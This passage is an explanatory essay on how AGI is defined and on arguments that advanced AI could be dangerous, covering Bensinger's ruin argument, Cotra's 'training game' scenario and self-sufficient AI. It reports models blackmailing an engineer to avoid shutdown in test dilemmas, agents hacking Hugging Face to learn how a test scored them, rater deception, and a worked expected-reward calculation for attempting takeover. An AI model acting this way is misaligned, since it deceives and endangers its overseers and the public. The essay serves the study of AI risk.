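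Chess and echolocation are better examples, because they do have patterns and people are still bad at them. Goldfeder and colleagues rightly say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. This is hardly reassuring, because if people are far from the best possible at things they have practised for centuries, machines have a lot of room to overtake them.

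Goldfeder and colleagues also say a useful definition of the field's goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable. They think most definitions of AGI fail at least one of these criteria.

- A definition that covers every computable task is not feasible, because finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each.
- A definition based on what humans can do is inconsistent, because it calls a limited range of abilities "general".
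- OpenAI's definition is not measurable, because testers would have to check an ever-growing list of tasks.

The second complaint is mostly about the word "general", which doesn't ordinarily mean "able to do everything". The paper responds that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that researchers who think people are general will set their goal too low by trying to copy people. That is a reasonable worry about research goals, but it doesn't make a broadly capable machine any less possible.

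Their substitute is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI, which they define as AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and of adapting to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. SAI does not fully meet their own criteria, because they leave open what counts as useful, and a measurement of learning speed depends on which skills the tester picks.

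SAI is also at least as alarming as AGI, so a safety researcher could switch from "AGI" to "SAI" without giving up any concerns. Google DeepMind's definition of AGI covers only most cognitive tasks, while an SAI could learn to beat people at all of them, including AI research, hacking and persuasion.

LeCun's forecasts fit this reading. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post about one of his talks, quotes him as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". One commenter noted that this would meet most people's definition of AGI. Another thought that just preferring a different term would be a "purely terminological complaint", though not a crazy one. LeCun is relaxed about the risks for a separate reason: he doesn't think intelligence brings a desire to dominate.

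Researchers still disagree about how to build such a system. Goldfeder and colleagues want many specialists, and think that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry. If engineers have to design and train each specialist, the engineers do most of the adapting, and their product is a very good Kludge AI. If one system can produce new specialists by itself, which the definition of SAI also allows, it is general in every sense that matters to Muehlhauser or Yudkowsky.

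### Strange intelligence

A system can be general without having a "level" of intelligence that one could compare with a person's. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. This ability is a matter of degree, but it varies along a huge number of dimensions. Reducing it to one number would require listing every kind of task and deciding how much each one counts, and equally plausible weights could give very different results.

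The two philosophers call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no person would make. They think this proves little about its overall ability, just as optical illusions prove little about ours. A high score on an IQ test also proves little, because although such scores may go along with other abilities in people, there is no reason to assume they do in a machine.

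This is compatible with Yudkowsky's ranking, which he called informal and meant for large differences. In the long run, Laplace's rule predicts as well as the fixed predictor on the 73% coin and better on every other coin, so it ranks higher no matter how the coins are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that people are broader than chess programs by almost any plausible measure. But today's best AI models are better than people at many tasks and worse at many others. Which is more intelligent overall depends on how the tasks are weighted, and the question may have no good answer.

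Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to become very capable without ever passing through a humanlike stage. If they are right, "human-level AI" would not work as a warning sign. They also doubt that AI will outperform people at virtually everything as long as it works so differently from a brain.

### A few methods or many

In a 2022 exchange with Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that superintelligence could be a coherent idea and still describe something nobody will ever build. He compared it to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and would recognise, although no single kind of body produces flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength. We have machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but they use different technologies, and Pinker thought the same was true of AI.

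In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson answered with an analogy to the digital computer. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked why anyone would expect one device to play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult sums. The sceptic would have been right that each of these was hard, but a single machine can do them all.

Whether different intellectual tasks need fundamentally different algorithms is an empirical question, which Karnofsky raised in 2016. Many people he spoke to assumed that they do, in which case reading scientific papers, choosing a research question and designing an experiment might each need its own breakthrough. Others thought a few broadly applicable methods might be enough for almost everything. Karnofsky considered the question wide open. Most past progress had come from specialised methods, but deep learning had recently improved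 image recognition, speech recognition and Go, and one system had learned to play many Atari games without special tuning for each. He thought it possible that deep learning, plus one to three more breakthroughs of that size, would be enough for transformative AI.

Eric Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a large collection of services, which he pictured as coming from specialised systems. A single large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, then turned out to be able to translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler acknowledged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that he had not anticipated this. He still saw plenty of specialisation, but it now came from adapting a general model to particular tasks.

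The reason to expect general models rather than many narrow ones is largely economic. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post, illustrates this with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate each task separately. Automating a thousand tasks would cost $1,000 trillion, and companies would do it slowly. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all thousand cost only about $2 trillion. Some specialisation would survive, because large general models are expensive to run and a translation program doesn't need the abilities of a chief executive.

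Since then, general models have also done well in fields where one might have expected specialized systems to win. OpenAI reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a general-purpose reasoning model, as Scientific American reported. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, pointed out in comments quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that earlier teams had spent years building systems that mastered Go or poker and did little else. In 2026 another OpenAI model disproved a longstanding conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes it as a general-purpose model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics.

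Muehlhauser's warning about chess applies here, since mathematics could be another field where machines excel for reasons that don't carry over to other work. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas language models do many other kinds of work, if unevenly. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some seemingly general models send each query to specialised parts of the network. This is a kind of specialisation, but it happens inside one system that a single company trains and sells for all kinds of work.

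By late 2026, the evidence clearly favoured a few broad methods for work that people do at a computer. The question was less settled for physical work. Only a year earlier, LeCun had complained that robots still couldn't do what any cat can.

Even a general technology need not become a single general agent. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler calls intelligence a resource that people can divide among many systems with limited jobs. He sees little to gain from putting all of it into a single powerful agent. But he has conceded that language models may make such agents easier to build than he once thought, and that someone will probably build them.

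## Whether the danger depends on the name

People can argue that AI is dangerous without settling what general intelligence is, by naming a dangerous ability and giving reasons to expect that AI will get it. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, and Ajeya Cotra both argued this way.

### STEM-level AGI

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard argument, with premises and a conclusion, that AGI would lead to ruin. Bensinger answered in 2023 with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He warned that people's actual reasons were many separate pieces of evidence rather than a tidy proof.

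He allowed that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, might already be AGI by some definitions. He therefore wrote about "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as human scientists do. Such a system might still know no physics, just as many clever people don't. His argument has five premises:

1. By default, a STEM-level AGI that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival will want to kill everyone if it can.
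2. By default, such systems won't value human survival.
3. Developers will make early systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. Given the first three premises, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone unless a breakthrough comes first, either in global coordination or in alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend).
5. Such a breakthrough is very unlikely to come in time.

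"Early" means within five years of the moment when some developer correctly realises that it could build such a system within a year.

The third premise rests partly on an argument about evolution. Human brains evolved to solve problems such as avoiding poisonous berries and winning allies. They did not evolve to do astrophysics, but the same abilities turned out to be enough for it and every other science. Bensinger inferred that whoever automates those abilities will get all the sciences at once.

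He also expected machines to pass human level almost immediately after reaching it. Go programs took about a year to progress from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best. Software can easily multiply long numbers that people can barely multiply in their heads, and it gets better with more computing power. Any one of several such advantages could put AI far ahead, so he thought it would be odd for AI to stay level with people for long.

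The evidence since 2023 is mixed. Bensinger quoted his colleague Nate Soares, who had written in 2021 that really good theorem proving would be very close to full AGI. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the research tasks that would take a person a few hours. If one set of abilities enabled progress in all the sciences at once, AI's progress in them should be more even than this. But Bensinger expected that no AI short of STEM-level AGI would match good scientists across *all* the work of even a single field, and no AI does that yet.

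One reader objected that experiments take time. An AI could propose thousands of new superconductors, but someone would still have to make and test them. Bensinger agreed that this might delay a catastrophe by some months, though he thought AI could learn a lot from data already online. The length of the delay matters greatly. In a comment on MIRI's essay *The problem*, another reader estimated that a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with near-human AGI before it became superintelligent.

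LeCun's view that intelligence brings no desire to dominate is an objection to the first premise. Bensinger answers that the danger lies in the plans, whatever the AI desires. He thinks that if a plan were picked at random from all those that would achieve some very hard goal, such as inventing a fast software copy of a human brain, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Almost any ambitious plan is more likely to work if it includes gathering resources and removing threats, and people are both a threat and a source of useful atoms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this tendency instrumental convergence. It doesn't require the AI to be conscious or to resemble a person. Having people carry out the steps may not help if they don't understand what the steps are for.

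This is a reasonable answer to LeCun, but developers train AI to produce plans that people like rather than picking plans at random. Bensinger therefore needs the further claim that current methods will produce AI whose plans resemble random ones more than those of a civilisation of human geniuses. He conceded that neither comparison is a very good approximation. Language models learn from human writing, which might make their plans more human. Bensinger replied that a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without resembling one.

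By 2025, MIRI was using the word "superintelligence" instead, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger's third premise suggests a likely reason. A STEM-level AGI threatens everyone mainly because developers would soon turn it into something that could defeat all of humanity. An argument that starts from superintelligence doesn't have to settle how soon that would happen. It also avoids a term that some people already apply to chatbots.

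The term "superintelligence" is a poor guide to when the danger begins. Karnofsky has argued that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Whether they would succeed depends on people's defences as well as the AIs' abilities.

### The training game

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) is an argument about how training shapes an AI's goals. In its scenario, an imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Cotra thought it would be reasonable to call Alex an AGI but generally avoided the term.

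She assumed, first, that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and don't stop before those models could defeat humanity. Her second assumption was that one training method, which rewards a model on many kinds of task using human ratings and other scores, is enough to produce such models. Her third was that companies work hard on everyday safety, such as preventing racist remarks, but take only the most obvious precautions against an AI takeover. She thought a takeover was more likely than not if all three held. She found the second plausible, but adopted the other two to see what would happen without a special effort, not because she believed them.

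Magma rewards Alex when people rate its work highly. Alex learns that it is a model in training and what its raters look for. When raters are mistaken, an honest answer scores worse than the one they want to hear. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by denying that the Earth goes round the Sun. The best strategy overall is to look good to the raters, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". More careful raters and more safety tests change what looks good, but Alex still gains by deceiving people whenever it can get away with it.

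This does little harm in the laboratory. Then Magma puts hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to work on research, including research on better chips and software for running Alex. Soon people can't follow what the copies are doing. Cotra compares these people to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. People have to reward Alex based on crude measures such as profits, and Alex could now get more reward by taking control of the reward itself.

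A rough calculation illustrates this last step. Suppose Alex gets 90% of the maximum reward while people are in charge, 100% after a successful takeover and nothing after a failed one. Attempting a takeover then has a higher expected reward than not attempting one if its chance of success is above 90%. If Magma instead punishes failure with a penalty nine times as large as the maximum reward, the threshold rises to 99%. The harsher penalty makes Alex wait for a better opportunity but doesn't remove the incentive. Cotra likewise expected that punishing failed attempts would mostly teach patience.

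Alex might not care about reward at all. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting friendship, money and prestige. Cotra thought Alex could probably get more of whatever it wanted if humans were not in charge.

Some people suggested to Cotra that training might favour honest models, because honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy. She thought it risky to rely on this, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist, yet fail to find a strategy that reliably scored better than honesty. Alex might also come to want to help people, but many other goals would lead to the same behaviour in the laboratory and so earn the same reward.

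In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about how a model should behave before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. So good behaviour in training doesn't determine a model's values, but developers may be able to influence those values in other ways.

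*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on older Anthropic models. It used fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas cut its misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advises a *user* who faces a dilemma worked as well as training on a set of dilemmas 28 times the size, and led to better results on a broader audit.

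This result is better than one would expect from Cotra's story. Giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma, so the model seems to have learned more than what its raters would catch. In other experiments, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

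But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, the case that worried Cotra. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly to learn how a test was scoring them, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover. One commenter thought the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their task. That is a fair description, but Cotra argues that a takeover would start in much the same way.

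Researchers are getting better at fixing failures they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers.

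In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic is more pessimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey wrote in December that it often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. One of Anthropic's newest models is also much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves people less to read when they look for signs of trouble. Lindsey's view of alignment training is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carries over much further than other training, and who tested it mostly on smaller models and a limited set of dilemmas.

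Cotra predicted in 2022 that the evidence would stay ambiguous. A model with good values will pass each new safety test, and so will a model that has learned to anticipate tests. Nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to take over the world. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, said he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

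### AI that no longer needs people

In the January 2026 issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed the milestone of self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems, with their machines and power supply, that could keep copying itself if every human died. This milestone doesn't depend on how developers train AI or what goals it has. The AIs would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed a similar definition of AGI.

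If AIs killed everyone before they could operate without humans, their power would eventually fail and they would stop too. So AIs with long-term goals would have a strong reason to become self-sufficient first. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI that kills everyone through a miscalculation, or whose goals don't require it to keep running afterwards.

The milestone depends on adoption as well as ability. AI that could run every power station would not be self-sufficient if people still ran them. Depending on adoption is a problem for Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, but Cotra considers it an advantage here. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, because it would be faster and cheaper. Anyone who expects them to hold back disagrees with her about what will happen, not just about terminology.

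Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks it will take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the two in Asterisk magazine, he put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

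Lee has written about robots for years and finds they always take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he saw sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still haven't. Humanoid robots are harder to build. Human hands are full of touch sensors and heal when cut, and a person can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days.

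Cotra thought robots' brains were probably holding them back more than their bodies, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. She also suggested that a superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agreed that smart enough AI would probably work something out, but thought it could take decades.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about how many robots an AI civilisation would need. Cotra thinks a reasonably large one would need millions, while Lee was thinking of 100 million to a billion. Cotra mentioned production of around 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If that doubled every year, factories would make about 10 million in ten years, which would be enough for her estimate. Reaching the low end of Lee's would take more than 13 years, even if no robot ever wore out.

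Lee's most persuasive objection is that companies have little reason to automate the last 1% of the work. A machine bolted to a factory floor can often do most of a job cheaply, as long as a person is there to load and fix it. These leftover jobs are spread around the world, and a mine in Chile needs someone on site. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many such jobs together, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time.

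Lee also doubted that AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, he said, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra replied that high demand for chips will give companies good reason to train AI on those jobs. She thought a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

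Even if Lee is right, people could lose control much sooner. Cotra conceded in January that AI might take over the world while still depending on people for physical work, or might trick or force people into building what it needs. Lee thought an AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He said this would take tens of millions of people, and he hoped they wouldn't put up with it. So robots' poor dexterity offers some protection against extinction, but much less against a takeover.

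### What an observer could check

STEM-level AGI is the hardest of these to recognise in advance. No exam directly measures "basic mental machinery", and a system that had it could still fail physics because it had never studied it. An observer could wait until AI did all the work of some hard science, but Bensinger thought humanity might then have only a few years or even months left.

Cotra's 2022 argument is easier to check one part at a time. An observer can see whether companies slow down, whether they still train models on human ratings, and whether models cheat when cheating is rewarded. But nobody can safely test the step from cheating to a takeover.

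An observer could track progress toward self-sufficient AI by estimating how many people the AIs still need. Cotra guesses tens of millions today, and wants someone to map the whole supply chain to get a better estimate. If the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced people might be enough to sustain a hostile AI. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra expects a confusing period near the end of the transition, when nobody is sure whether AIs can replace the last few human workers.

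None of these arguments depends on the word "AGI". Bensinger's term contains it, but he could have written "AI that can do any hard science" without changing a premise. The arguments do require AI with broad abilities. Alex has to plan well in almost any field, and robots that keep a power grid running have to deal with whatever breaks. Cotra accepted that transformative AI might instead come from many models that plan well only in narrow areas, as Drexler proposed. Her argument about Alex applies much less directly to such models.
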